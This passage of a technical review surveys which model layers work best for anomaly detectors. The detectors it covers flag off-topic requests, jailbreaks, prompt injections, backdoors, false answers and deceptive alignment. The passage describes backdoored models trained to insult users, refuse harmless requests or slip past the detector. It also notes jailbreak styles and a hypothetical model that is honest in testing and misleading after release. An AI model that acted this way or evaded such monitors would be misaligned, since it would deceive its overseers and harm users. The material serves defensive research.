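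A developer who copies the method should fit the second detector to normal texts held out from the first detector's training. The paper defines the reference scores on the training examples, which makes them too low. For example, with a nearest-neighbour score, each training example would be its own nearest neighbour unless the developer excludes it.

Using all layers also takes more memory. The language model computes all the activations anyway, but a Mahalanobis detector for 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each needs 32 covariance matrices, which together take up about 2 gigabytes. Keeping separate matrices for each class multiplies this total by the number of classes.

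### Training a model to combine its layers

A developer can train the model to produce one vector that draws on all its layers, instead of combining scores afterwards. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2022) did this with BERT-base, which has 12 layers. They averaged the activations over the tokens at each layer and used a small network to compress each average from 768 numbers to 64. They then joined the 12 short vectors into a single vector of 768 numbers, and based the anomaly score on its cosine similarity to the nearest training example.

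Training used a contrastive loss that pulled together the vectors of requests of the same type and pushed apart those of different types. A second loss term discouraged neighbouring layers from contributing the same information. It penalised any position in the short vectors whose values in adjacent layers had a correlation of 0.5 or more.

The normal data were requests to an assistant. In the harder tests, Cho and colleagues divided the request types of one dataset at random and treated half as anomalies. In the easier ones, the anomalies came from another dataset. The table compares their method with an ordinary BERT classifier, for which they used either the last layer or the sum of the cosine scores from all layers:

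| Normal data | Anomalies | Last layer | Sum of layers | Trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Banking77 | Other half | 0.886 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Half of CLINC150 | Other half | 0.921 | 0.924 | 0.949 |
| CLINC150 | Banking77 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| CLINC150 | Snips | 0.961 | 0.977 | 0.982 |

On Banking77, with a threshold that passed 95 per cent of normal requests, the last layer missed 56 per cent of the anomalies and the trained combination missed 36 per cent. The improvement looks modest when measured by AUROC.

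Most of this improvement came from contrastive training rather than from combining layers. When Cho and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time on Banking77, contrastive training alone raised the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.917, nearly three quarters of the total gain. Connecting all the layers raised it to 0.922, and the term that keeps layers different raised it to 0.928. Leaving out the lower six layers lowered the AUROC by only about 0.003.

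The upper layers of the ordinary classifier generally detected anomalies better than the lower ones, though the last layer was not always the best. This only partly fits the second claim, since layers near the end tended to do better than those in the middle.

Summing scores was also less reliable than it looks in the table. With the Mahalanobis distance, the sum did worse than the last layer on Banking77 (0.872 against 0.886). Cho and colleagues suspect this is because cosine similarity always lies between −1 and 1, while a Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit. That would also explain why the plain average of Mahalanobis distances did so badly in the larger benchmark.

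Even with access to every layer, the trained combination still relied heavily on single words and sometimes missed differences in meaning. It accepted a question about cheap rental skis as a request to rent a car, and a question about the best oil for chicken as one about changing a car's oil.

### Transitions between layers

A detector can also check whether the features at one layer lead to the usual features at the next. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tested this on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an autoregressive model. They wanted a specialised assistant to be able to reject requests outside its field, using only examples from within that field.

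They ran the residual stream at each layer through a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, averaged the feature values over the tokens and discarded features that are active in a large share of all text. They then kept the ten strongest features at each layer. From the reference data they counted how often feature i at one layer occurred together with feature j at the next. The estimated probability of the transition is

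p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

where C(i, j) is that count, N(i) is the total of the counts for feature i, D is the number of features and α is a small constant that keeps unseen transitions from having a probability of zero. The anomaly score is the average of −log p over all pairs of active features and all layers.

Suppose feature i was active in 100 reference texts. Each text has ten active features at the next layer, so N(i) is 1,000. If feature j was one of them in 80 texts and α is 0.01, the transition from i to j has a probability of about 0.07 and adds 2.7 to the sum that is averaged. A transition that never occurred adds 11.7.

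To test whether transitions between layers matter, Shaheen and Mendelson used a simpler score based only on whether a combination of features had occurred in the reference data. The average AUROC over twelve pairs of normal and anomalous data was 0.84 when they checked the features at each layer separately, 0.92 for pairs of features in adjacent layers, and 0.91 for sequences across three layers. So transitions do contain extra information, and pairs of adjacent layers capture nearly all of it.

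The experiment also offers a little support for the middle layers. Texts on the same topic shared more of their ten strongest features in the middle layers than in early or late ones. But as Shaheen and Mendelson point out, the features that texts on a topic share may not be specific to it. A feature active for nearly all news would increase the overlap among business news texts without helping to separate them from sports news.

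The evidence that sparse features are necessary is weak. When the researchers replaced them with the 32 largest entries of the raw activation at each layer, the AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75 with the same scoring method. But keeping only those entries discards most of the activation's information, so this was not a fair test of ordinary activations. The researchers also did not compare their method with a standard distance at the last layer, so it is unclear whether a detector on Gemma 2 needs several layers.

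### Detectors that use only the output

Some detectors do very well without any middle-layer activations. One compares the language model with a copy that has had further training on the reference data. Both models calculate how probable the text is, and the anomaly score is

log p_original(text) − log p_copy(text)

The further training makes texts like the reference data more probable, so for a normal text the second term is larger and the score is low. Other texts gain less, or become less probable. Long texts and texts with rare words are improbable under any model, and dividing by the original model's probability also corrects for this. But the developer has to train a second model and run both on every request.

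Shaheen and Mendelson used this likelihood ratio as their main comparison. The AUROCs for the smaller Gemma model were:

| Normal data | Anomalies | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | IMDB film reviews | 0.917 | 0.998 |
| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI sentence pairs | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| One AGNews topic (average of four) | Other three topics | 0.920 | 0.765 |
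| Five SNIPS request types | Two other types | 0.970 | 0.975 |
| 150 CLINC150 request types | Requests of no known type | 0.739 | 0.866 |

If the anomalies come from a very different source, the likelihood ratio detects them almost perfectly, so a better layer can add little. Internal features had a clear advantage only for news topics. Further training on business news probably also raises the likelihood of sports news, because the two share a style, and the ratio then separates them poorly.

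Some of the errors on AGNews were reasonable. The detector trained on business news was most likely to accept science and technology stories about company profits, and the one trained on science and technology accepted business stories about software.

Transitions did worst on CLINC150, where the normal data cover 150 types of request. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the autoencoder's features are too coarse to tell so many types apart. The 9-billion-parameter model did better than the smaller one there, with 0.836, but worse on AGNews, SNIPS and a third set of requests. These results show no general trend with model size.

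The output of an embedding model can also be enough for a detector. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a detector for harmful text from the final embeddings of three embedding models, including Qwen3-Embedding. They fitted it to about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. For each new text, the detector measures how the embedding is positioned relative to its neighbours, for example whether it falls within the region that the safe prompts occupy, and then scores how unusual those measurements are.

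This detector flagged 2.0 and 3.5 per cent of safe prompts when set to catch 95 per cent of the offensive texts in two collections. The best of the other systems tested flagged 75.2 and 61.7 per cent. In a simpler test with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, the plain Mahalanobis distance of an embedding reached an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for the ordinary distance.

Those two collections consist of tweets, while the safe examples are instructions to an assistant. The detector could therefore do well by recognising tweets, without representing offence. But it also reduced unnecessary refusals by 75 per cent on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. A detector that only told tweets from instructions would be less likely to achieve this.

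These results are consistent with the evidence that final layers are weak in ordinary language models, since embedding models are an exception. They also mean that a developer can often avoid choosing a layer by running a small embedding model alongside the main one. This works only for anomalies in the text itself, because a separate model cannot be used to detect when the main model has processed a normal text in an unusual way.

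Fine-tuning may also partly explain why the last layer looked weak in the two studies of classifiers. Ganguly and colleagues describe earlier work by Uppaal and colleagues, according to which language models group texts neatly by field until fine-tuning for a task breaks these groups up. Anomalies can then be harder to detect if they fall in the gaps. If so, a developer who uses the last layer of a general model may lose less than the results for BERT classifiers suggest.

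In the benchmark of 180 dataset pairs, scores based on the classifier's confidence in its label reached an average AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for distances at the last layer. A classifier can be very confident in its label for a text unrelated to its task.

### Image models

In image models too, the best layer depends on the kind of anomaly. The pattern is easier to see there because early layers are known to represent edges and textures. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2025) measured detection at each layer of a ResNet18 network trained to recognise ten kinds of object. Early layers were good at detecting changes in image quality, such as noise and fog, while the best layers for detecting new kinds of object tended to be later.

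The best hidden layer beat the network's output for all 19 types of image damage. With fog, for example, its AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.71 for the output. But Guglielmo and Masana picked the best layer for each case knowing which images were anomalous. They also reversed the score for layers that scored anomalies lower than normal images. A user without examples of anomalies could not pick the layer or the direction of the score this way. When they combined the layers using only normal images, the result was worse on average than the output alone.

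One comparison covered three network designs, each tested on eight combinations of normal and anomalous images. Even when the best hidden layer was chosen with the answers known, it detected anomalies better than the output in only 16 of the 24 cases. It failed to do so most often with a transformer, the design closest to a language model.

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for seven families of image models, most of them transformers. The final layer was usually the best single layer, and any gain from switching to an earlier one was small and inconsistent. Combining the final layer with a few others helped more. The best combinations had three to six layers, and adding more could make detection worse. CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, gained the most, while a standard transformer trained on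 labelled images gained almost nothing.

Their method for choosing the combination needs only normal images. For each candidate set of layers, it averages a confidence score over the layers, puts the normal images' scores into a histogram and computes the histogram's entropy. It then picks the set with the lowest entropy, meaning that normal images get very similar scores. With ImageNet photographs as the normal data, this reduced the average false positive rate of one CLIP model from 42 to 31 per cent, but on one of the four anomalous datasets the rate rose from 37 to 46 per cent.

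A detector needs to give normal data similar scores and anomalies different ones. A detector that gave every input the same score would be useless, yet it would have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible. The method avoids this extreme by always including the final layer, which is known to work fairly well in these models. The same rule would be riskier for a language model, where the final layer may be the weak one.

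### Choosing layers without anomalous examples

A developer who has no example anomalies cannot identify the best layer but can still avoid bad choices. The procedure below combines the methods above, though none of these studies tested it as a whole.

1. Decide whether the main model's activations are needed. If the detector only has to reject texts from distant topics or sources, start with the final embedding of a separate embedding model, or with a likelihood ratio. Activations of the main model are necessary for anomalies in how it processes a text.

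2. Divide the normal texts into three groups. Use one to fit a detector at each layer, one to learn how the scores of different layers normally vary together, and one to set the threshold.

3. Choose three to six layers before looking at any results. A reasonable set for a 32-layer model would be layers 8, 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31, which covers the middle as well as the upper layers that did well in several comparisons. Layer 31 replaces the last one because the very end of a next-token model is where sentence similarity tends to suffer. For a model trained to produce embeddings or labels, include the last layer itself.

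4. Make stand-in anomalies by leaving out part of the normal data, as Cho and colleagues did. An airline could fit the detectors without any requests about lost luggage and check how well each layer flags them. It should then repeat this with other types of request. A layer that does well every time is a better choice than one that comes first once and fails elsewhere.

5. Test for false alarms on normal texts that differ in harmless ways, such as requests from a later month or in another language. If a layer's threshold should flag 5 per cent of normal texts and it flags 30 per cent of these, leave that layer out. This test must go together with the previous one, since a layer that never flags anything would pass it.

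6. Combine the remaining layers with an isolation forest, or put their scores on a common scale and average them. To do the latter, subtract each layer's normal mean and divide by its standard deviation. Set one threshold for the combined score. If four layers each had their own 5 per cent threshold and any of them could raise an alarm, up to 20 per cent of normal texts would be flagged.

7. Compare the combination with the best single layer on types of stand-in anomaly that played no part in the earlier choices. If the difference is small, use the single layer, which is faster and easier to maintain.

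Stand-ins made from normal requests represent new topics. They provide little evidence about which layer would detect a harmful request on a familiar topic, and almost none about which would detect unusual processing. If the developer is mainly concerned about those two cases, a ranking of layers based on stand-ins is less trustworthy, and keeping several layers in the detector is safer.

In the experiment with harmful requests, ten examples of real anomalies improved detection more than choosing between reasonable layers usually does. A developer should therefore save every confirmed anomaly and train a small classifier on them, but keep the original detector running to catch new kinds.

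## Matching the layer to the kind of anomaly

A developer who knows which anomalies matter most has some basis for choosing a layer in advance. Rare words and odd strings of characters tend to stand out in early layers, plain harmful requests nearer the middle, and hidden behaviour that an attacker trained into the model mostly in later layers. These depths are approximate and vary with the model and how the detector measures distance. Some anomalies, such as questions that a model will answer falsely, hardly stand out at any layer before the model starts to write.

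### Odd words, bad grammar and nonsense

The idea that the right layer depends on the kind of anomaly goes back at least to *How is BERT surprised?*, which tested three older models with 12 layers each: BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The researchers fitted a Gaussian to the token activations at each layer, using 1,000 ordinary English sentences. A token's anomaly score was its negative log-likelihood under that Gaussian, and a sentence's score was the sum of its tokens' scores. They then compared pairs of sentences, one normal and one faulty, that usually differed in a single word.

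In the lower layers, the score closely followed word frequency. Activations for common words were near the centre of the Gaussian, and those for rare words were further out. This effect faded towards the upper layers. A detector that uses an early layer may therefore flag a harmless text because it contains an unusual name or technical term.

For each type of fault, the researchers divided the average difference in score between faulty and normal sentences by the standard deviation of that difference. In RoBERTa, the faults became visible at different depths:

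| Fault | Example | Layers where it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | "The cats won't eating the food that Mary gives them" | from layers 3–4 (25–33% depth) |
| Meaning | "The cats won't bake the food that Mary gives them" | 9 and above (75% depth or more) |
| Common sense | "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had served" | none |

The second row is the least certain. One test of meaning, which used sentences such as "The pilot amazed the airplane after the intense class", produced high scores in early layers, much as bad grammar did. In BERT and XLNet, only grammatical errors stood out. Where errors of meaning did show up later, they appeared in layers above the middle of the model.

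RoBERTa could often recognise the commonsense faults from its word probabilities. When the researchers hid the critical word and compared the probabilities of the two candidates, RoBERTa preferred the sensible word in 88 and 94 per cent of pairs in two of the commonsense tests. On the same tests, the Gaussian score at its best layer picked the right sentence in 58 and 49 per cent of pairs, no better than chance. The model had the relevant knowledge, but implausible events didn't move its activations away from those of normal sentences.

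Over a broad collection of 67,000 sentence pairs, mostly about grammar, the best layer was 9 in BERT, 11 in RoBERTa and 6 in XLNet. All three models did much worse at the last layer. Correlations also mattered here, with a full covariance matrix giving an accuracy of 0.83 in RoBERTa, compared with 0.76 for a diagonal one. The contrast with the few-shot experiments on RoBERTa classifiers, where correlations didn't matter, may be due to the amount of data, since 1,000 sentences contain about 15,000 tokens and each token counts as an example.

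### Scoring the change between layers

More recent work looks for attacks instead of bad sentences. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) presents a single detector for jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injections. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that stays hidden until the prompt contains a trigger. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material the model has to process, such as an email.

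The detector needs about 200 clean examples and no attacks. It works on the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything:

1. Subtract the activation at each layer from the activation at the next, δₖ = hₖ₊₁ − hₖ. Because the residual stream is a running sum, this difference is what the next layer added.
2. Standardise each number in δₖ with its mean and standard deviation over the clean examples, and take the length of the result, sₖ = ‖(δₖ − μₖ)/σₖ‖. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations.
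3. Put the layers on a common scale by subtracting each layer's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives a vector z with one number per layer.
4. Combine the layers into D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − z̄)), where z̄ is the average of z and Σ is its covariance matrix, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.
5. Score each clean example with a covariance matrix estimated from the other 199, and set the threshold so that 10 per cent of the clean examples exceed it.

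Two hundred examples are enough because the only full covariance matrix is the one across layers, which is 32 by 32 in Llama 3 8B. A matrix for the activations themselves would be 4,096 by 4,096. Combining the layers also means the developer doesn't have to choose one, as with the isolation forest for text classifiers.

Using differences changes what a layer's score means. Suppose one number in the activation normally rises by 1 at each layer, and an attack makes the second layer add 5 more than usual:

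| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal activation | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Activation under attack | 10 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Departure in the activation | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Departure in the change from the previous layer | – | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The activation stays unusual from layer 2 onwards, but the difference is unusual only at layer 2. In a real model, the later layers would also react to the altered activation, so the contrast would be less clear. Differences are still better for finding the layer where an anomaly begins, while activations are better for finding which layers it is present in.

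Min and colleagues made 14 backdoored versions of each of four models, combining seven kinds of trigger with two hidden behaviours: insulting the user and refusing harmless requests. The results were:

| Model | Layers | Triggered prompts that got through | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 0.7% | 14.8% |
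| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 1.3% | 15.7% |

These averages leave out one version of Llama 3 and one of Qwen2.5 14B that misbehaved even without the trigger. Including them raises the share that got through to 9.4 and 6.8 per cent.

The detection rates are impressive, but the detector also blocks about one normal prompt in seven. This false positive rate is above the 10 per cent target, and few services could tolerate it. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to random variation with only 200 examples. But random variation should sometimes put the rate below the target, and the average rate was too high in every model. The excess may be partly because step 5 re-estimates only the covariance of the layer scores. The means and standard deviations in steps 2 and 3 still come from all 200 examples, which makes the scores of those examples slightly too low.

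A simpler detector that used only the third layer from the end let through 14.2 per cent of triggered prompts in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.9 per cent for the detector that combined layers. In Gemma 2 the single-layer detector was slightly better (0.1 against 0.7 per cent), and in the other two models the results were close. Combining layers helped a lot in one of the four models, but a developer would not have known beforehand which one.

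Combining layers also makes evasion harder. Min and colleagues trained some backdoors in Llama 3 to keep the combined score low. At one training strength, 97 per cent of the triggered prompts for one backdoor got past the single-layer detector, but 15.5 per cent got past the combined one. At a higher strength, 76.5 per cent of the triggered prompts for another backdoor got past the combined detector.

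### Three kinds of attack, three depths

Min and colleagues report preliminary evidence that jailbreaks show up in early layers, prompt injections in the middle and backdoors later. The evidence for backdoors is the most detailed. The table gives the average AUROC of a single layer in each third of the model:

| Model | First third | Middle third | Last third | Backdoors with their best layer in the last third |
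|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.675 | 0.807 | 0.821 | 4 of 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.605 | 0.794 | 0.892 | 9 of 14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.518 | 0.827 | 0.955 | 11 of 14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.580 | 0.722 | 0.872 | 10 of 14 |

Late layers were best on average in every model. In Llama 3, however, the best layer for a given backdoor was more often in the middle third, and three backdoors were easiest to detect in the first third.

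For jailbreaks, Min and colleagues used the original models without backdoors. They included harmful requests with no disguise as a control, to separate the effect of the framing from that of the content:

| Prompt | Share flagged, by model | Layers with the largest deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Template that gives the model an unrestricted persona | 92–100% | 0–5 |
| Harmful request with an optimised, meaningless string attached | 66–99% | 0–5 |
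| Softer role-play | 62–100% | 3–12 |
| Harmful request alone | 27–92% | 12–23 |

The detector flagged 13 to 22 per cent of clean prompts in this test. In Llama 3, it flagged 27 per cent of undisguised requests, which is not much better than its 13 per cent false alarm rate for that model. Layers 12 to 23 are at about 38 to 72 per cent depth in Llama 3. The control row is the most interesting for the question of semantic features, because undisguised requests have no strange form for an early layer to detect. Their deviations were largest around the middle of the model, but the detector was also worst at flagging them.

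The early signal for meaningless strings fits the older finding about rare words. If such a string comes last in the prompt, the last token is unusual, so detecting it doesn't require understanding the request.

The prompt injections came from a public benchmark with 100 emails and 100 programming questions. Each had a clean version, one with an unrelated instruction added and one with malicious code added. The detector caught every injected instruction in all four models. It also caught all the malicious code in emails, where code is out of place, but among programming questions it caught only 43 per cent in Llama 3. Length doesn't explain these results, because longer injections raised the score less than shorter ones. However, the published examples introduce the injected instruction with a label in capitals, which probably made detection easier.

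Injections often, but not always, cause the largest shifts in the middle layers. For malicious code, the three layers with the largest shifts were in the middle in seven of eight combinations of model and task, and slightly earlier in the eighth. For injected instructions, they were in the middle in only four of eight. In the other four, including three of the four models on programming questions, the largest shifts were mainly in late layers. In Llama 3, the same sort of instruction caused the largest shifts around layers 9 to 13 when it was in an email, and around layers 24 to 29 when it was in a programming question.

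The detailed results also rank layers by AUROC for backdoors but by the size of the average deviation for jailbreaks and injections. A layer can have a large average deviation and still separate anomalous from normal inputs poorly if its scores vary a lot. It would be safer to treat the three depths as a reason to monitor layers throughout the model than as a guide to picking one.

### Studies that find jailbreaks in later layers

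In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about jailbreaks. They applied the logit lens at eight layers and measured the uncertainty of the next-token prediction at each position in the prompt. The average uncertainty was an unreliable signal, but the trend in uncertainty across the prompt was more consistent.

One of their measures of trend is Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of positions:

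τ = (pairs in which uncertainty rises − pairs in which it falls) / all pairs

If the uncertainty at four positions is 5, 4, 3 and 3.5, it rises in one of the six pairs and falls in the other five, so τ = (1 − 5)/6 ≈ −0.67. A simpler measure, monotonicity, is the share of single steps that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is down, the monotonicity in this example is 2/3.

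At about 69 per cent depth, monotonicity had an average AUROC of 0.94 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 0.76 in Gemma 7B. The signal was strongest at roughly 50 to 85 per cent depth. From 69 per cent depth to the final layer, the AUROC of Kendall's τ fell from 0.80 to 0.72 in Llama and from 0.80 to 0.46 in Gemma, but only from 0.75 to 0.74 in Qwen3.

The method needs no training, but it does need some labelled prompts. Uncertainty tends to fall over a harmful prompt in Llama and Qwen3 and to rise in Gemma, so someone has to find the direction first. Nikolenko and colleagues also chose the 69 per cent layer because it did best on average across their models.

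In a harder test, where the harmless prompts deliberately resembled harmful ones, the average AUROC for monotonicity fell to 0.35 in Llama and Qwen3 and 0.44 in Gemma. The harmless prompts now tended to score as more harmful than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal follows a prompt's structure, not its harmful meaning. A peak at intermediate layers therefore doesn't prove that semantic features produced it.

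Two other studies trained classifiers on labelled prompts at every layer. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues trained small neural networks to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones by the last token's activation. Accuracy reached 99 per cent in intermediate layers. They report that the signal of harm often appears there even when the model goes on to comply, and that later layers weaken or override it. In their view, many jailbreaks succeed because the model fails to act on this information. That is plausible, but a classifier can't show that the model normally uses the information to refuse.

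*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) found that jailbreaks become reliably separable in early layers. The study tested eight models, including base models, instruction-tuned versions and a state-space model, Mamba. For each layer, Kadali and Papalexakis arranged the activations in a three-way table of prompts, token positions and activation entries, and approximated this table with 20 simple patterns. They then used a classifier to detect jailbreaks from each prompt's weights on these patterns. The jailbreaks mostly relied on personas, role-play and explicit orders to ignore safety rules, and none used optimised strings.

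They also tried skipping the layers where the classifier detected a probable jailbreak. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safeguards, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. Garbled output counted as a successful defence against a jailbreak, so the experiment shows that the model needed the skipped layers to carry out the request, but those layers may not do anything specific to jailbreaks.

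### What could explain the disagreement

Most of the conflict between these results disappears when similar prompts are compared. The prompts that Nikolenko and colleagues call jailbreaks come from collections made up mostly of harmful requests without elaborate disguise. They resemble the control prompts of Min and colleagues, which deviated most at layers 12 to 23. Nikolenko and colleagues' range of 50 to 85 per cent depth would be layers 16 to 27 in a 32-layer model, so the two results overlap. The 2022 experiment with helpful and harmful requests also found that middle layers worked best in large models. For personas and role-play, however, Min and colleagues and Kadali and Papalexakis both found a signal in early layers.

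Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) support this explanation more directly in *Hiding in Plain Text*. They built pairs of prompts with the same goal in different framings, or the same framing around different goals. They used these pairs to train a small network to split a model's activation into one vector for the goal and another for the framing. The two signals were concentrated at different layers. An anomaly detector using only the framing vector detected disguised requests better than existing methods. However, the training pairs included jailbreak prompts, so the full system had seen examples of what it was meant to detect.

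The choice between activations and differences probably matters too. Suppose information about a strange persona enters the residual stream at an early layer and stays there. A detector based on differences would score highest at that layer, but a classifier on activations could do well at every later layer. So the early separability that Kadali and Papalexakis found doesn't mean early layers are the best ones to use.

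Token position may be as important as the layer. Min and colleagues used the last token, as did Liu, He and colleagues. If every prompt ends with the same chat marker, an attack can affect the early layers at that token only through attention. Nikolenko and colleagues instead measured a trend over all positions, and they relied on the logit lens, which favours later layers.

Labels make a large difference for undisguised harmful requests. Min and colleagues' unlabelled detector had an AUROC of 0.65 in Llama 3 and 0.94 in Qwen2.5 14B, while an existing method that trains on labelled attacks scored at least 0.98 in all four models. The activations evidently contained the information needed to detect these requests, but in the smaller models it didn't make them unusual enough for the unlabelled detector. The best layer for a probe trained on labels is therefore not always the best layer for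 an anomaly detector.

None of these studies varied one factor at a time. A fair test would take the same harmful requests with and without a disguise, and compare activations with differences at the same token and layer. It would also need harmless requests in the same disguises, because a detector could otherwise succeed by recognising the style.

### False answers

Min and colleagues' anomaly score was close to useless for predicting which questions a model would get wrong, even though a model might process a question differently when it doesn't know the answer. On 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, the score's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58 in three models, and no single layer did better than 0.62.

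The difficulty resembles that of the commonsense sentences in *How is BERT surprised?*. A question that a model answers wrongly can be ordinary in wording and topic, so its activation need not lie far from those of other questions. However, Min and colleagues found that layer scores varied more among questions that Llama 3 got wrong. The effect was weaker in Qwen2.5 7B and absent in Gemma 2. Probes trained on labelled statements can do much better, and those for Qwen2.5 worked best in layers above the middle of the model.

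Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, checked for hallucinations after the model had answered. They treated the choice of each token as a classification and used two scores from out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers. Both scores are computed from what the paper calls the penultimate-layer feature, which is the vector just before the output step in an image classifier and the final layer's activation in a language model. The study therefore provides no evidence for middle layers.

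One score measures how far the activation is from a point where a different token would win. If w_a and w_b are the readout's vectors for the winning token and an alternative, and z is the activation, the distance is

|(w_a − w_b)·z| / ‖w_a − w_b‖

for a readout without bias terms. Suppose w_a = (1, 0) and w_b = (0, 1). An activation of (3, 1) is 1.41 from the boundary, and one of (2.1, 1.9) is only 0.14 from it, so a small change would make the other token win. The method divides the distance by the length of the activation, then averages over the likeliest alternatives and over all tokens of the answer. Low averages suggest a false answer. The other score measures how closely the activation points towards the winning token's vector.

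On three sets of reasoning questions, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78 in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. Perplexity, which uses only the probabilities of the answer's tokens, had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.73. On open-ended questions about misconceptions, both new scores reached about 0.68, compared with 0.64 for perplexity. The new scores' advantage over perplexity can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

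These scores are anomaly scores only in a loose sense, because they don't compare the answer with reference data. The original image methods subtract the average activation of the training data. For these language models, Liu and colleagues replaced that average with a calculated point, which is zero when the readout has no bias terms. On one dataset this worked better than an average from real examples (0.66 against 0.63). The scores measure how undecided the model was between tokens, so a model that is confidently wrong would look normal.

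### Where to look for each anomaly

The depths in the table below are starting points for a developer's own tests. Where the evidence is weak, a detector that covers several depths is safer than one that uses only the listed layer.

| Anomaly | Best depth found | Models | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | Lowest layers | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | Good: the same trend in all three |
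| Bad grammar | Visible from 25–33% | RoBERTa | Moderate: three tests agree on the depth |
| Words that don't fit in meaning | 75% and above | RoBERTa | Weak: one test disagrees, and the other two models show nothing |
| Implausible events | None | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet | Moderate, but only for a Gaussian score |
| Jailbreaks with a persona or role-play | Early, up to about 40% | Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, GPT-J, Mamba | Moderate: two different methods agree |
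| Jailbreaks with a meaningless string | First fifth | Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 | Weak: one study |
| Undisguised harmful requests | About 40–85% | Llama, Qwen, Gemma | Moderate: several methods agree, but prompt style may explain part of it |
| Prompt injections | Middle for code, middle or late for instructions | Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 | Weak: one benchmark, and the depth changes with the task |
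| Backdoors | Usually the last third, but often the middle in Llama 3 | Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 | Moderate: 56 backdoored models, but one study |
| False answers, before the model writes | None | Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 | Moderate for unlabelled scores: one study |
| False answers, after the model writes | Final layer | Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 | Weak on depth: the scores use no other layer |

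## Detecting misaligned behaviour without examples of it

Developers worry most about misbehaviour they have never seen. For example, a model might answer honestly throughout testing and start to mislead its users after release. A detector fitted only to trusted behaviour could in principle catch this change. Researchers have tested such detectors on models they trained to misbehave in known ways, and the results range from almost perfect to no better than chance. Middle layers did best in some of these experiments, but several of the strongest results come from detectors that combine all layers, and a recent benchmark uses only the last layer.

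### The normal reason for an answer

ARC explains mechanistic anomaly detection with the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. But a thief could tamper with the cameras or leave a fake, and the model might then predict the same picture. ARC proposes finding the normal reason for the picture in the trusted data, then checking whether that reason also explains the prediction for a new case.

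In ARC's notation, f(x) is a number describing the model's output on an input x, such as how safe the diamond appears, and E[f] is its average over the trusted data. A new input x* is an anomaly if the normal reasons account for little of the difference f(x*) − E[f].

One motive for this work is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. ARC hopes that honest answers in training and strategic ones after release come from different mechanisms, even if they involve the same parts of the model. A detector could then flag a strategic answer, and the developer could shut the model down and retrain it on that case. ARC concedes that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can work out the right answer to the flagged case.

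When ARC published the idea in 2022, it had no adequate definition of a "reason". Most experiments since then have used a cruder substitute, counting a case as anomalous if the model's activations are far from those on trusted cases. This method can flag harmless cases, and it might miss a strategic lie that changes the activations very little.

### Probes that keep reporting the truth

The "quirky" models, which answer correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob, come from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. The researchers wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and gave Bob a fairly plausible mistake for each set. For sums, Bob adds one to the first digit of the correct answer, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68. He calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. The researchers fine-tuned eight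 models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each set separately, producing 96 quirky models.

They then trained linear probes at every layer, using only Alice's prompts, to predict whether she would call a statement true. On these prompts the truth and the model's output coincide, so a probe could learn to track either. Bob's prompts distinguish the two, because on questions where he and Alice disagree, a probe that tracks the truth has an AUROC of 1 and one that tracks the model's output has an AUROC of 0.

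In the middle layers, the probes' predictions usually matched the correct answer even when the model gave Bob's wrong one. Probes on later layers were less predictable and sometimes matched the model's output instead. Early layers contained little information about either the correct answer or the output.

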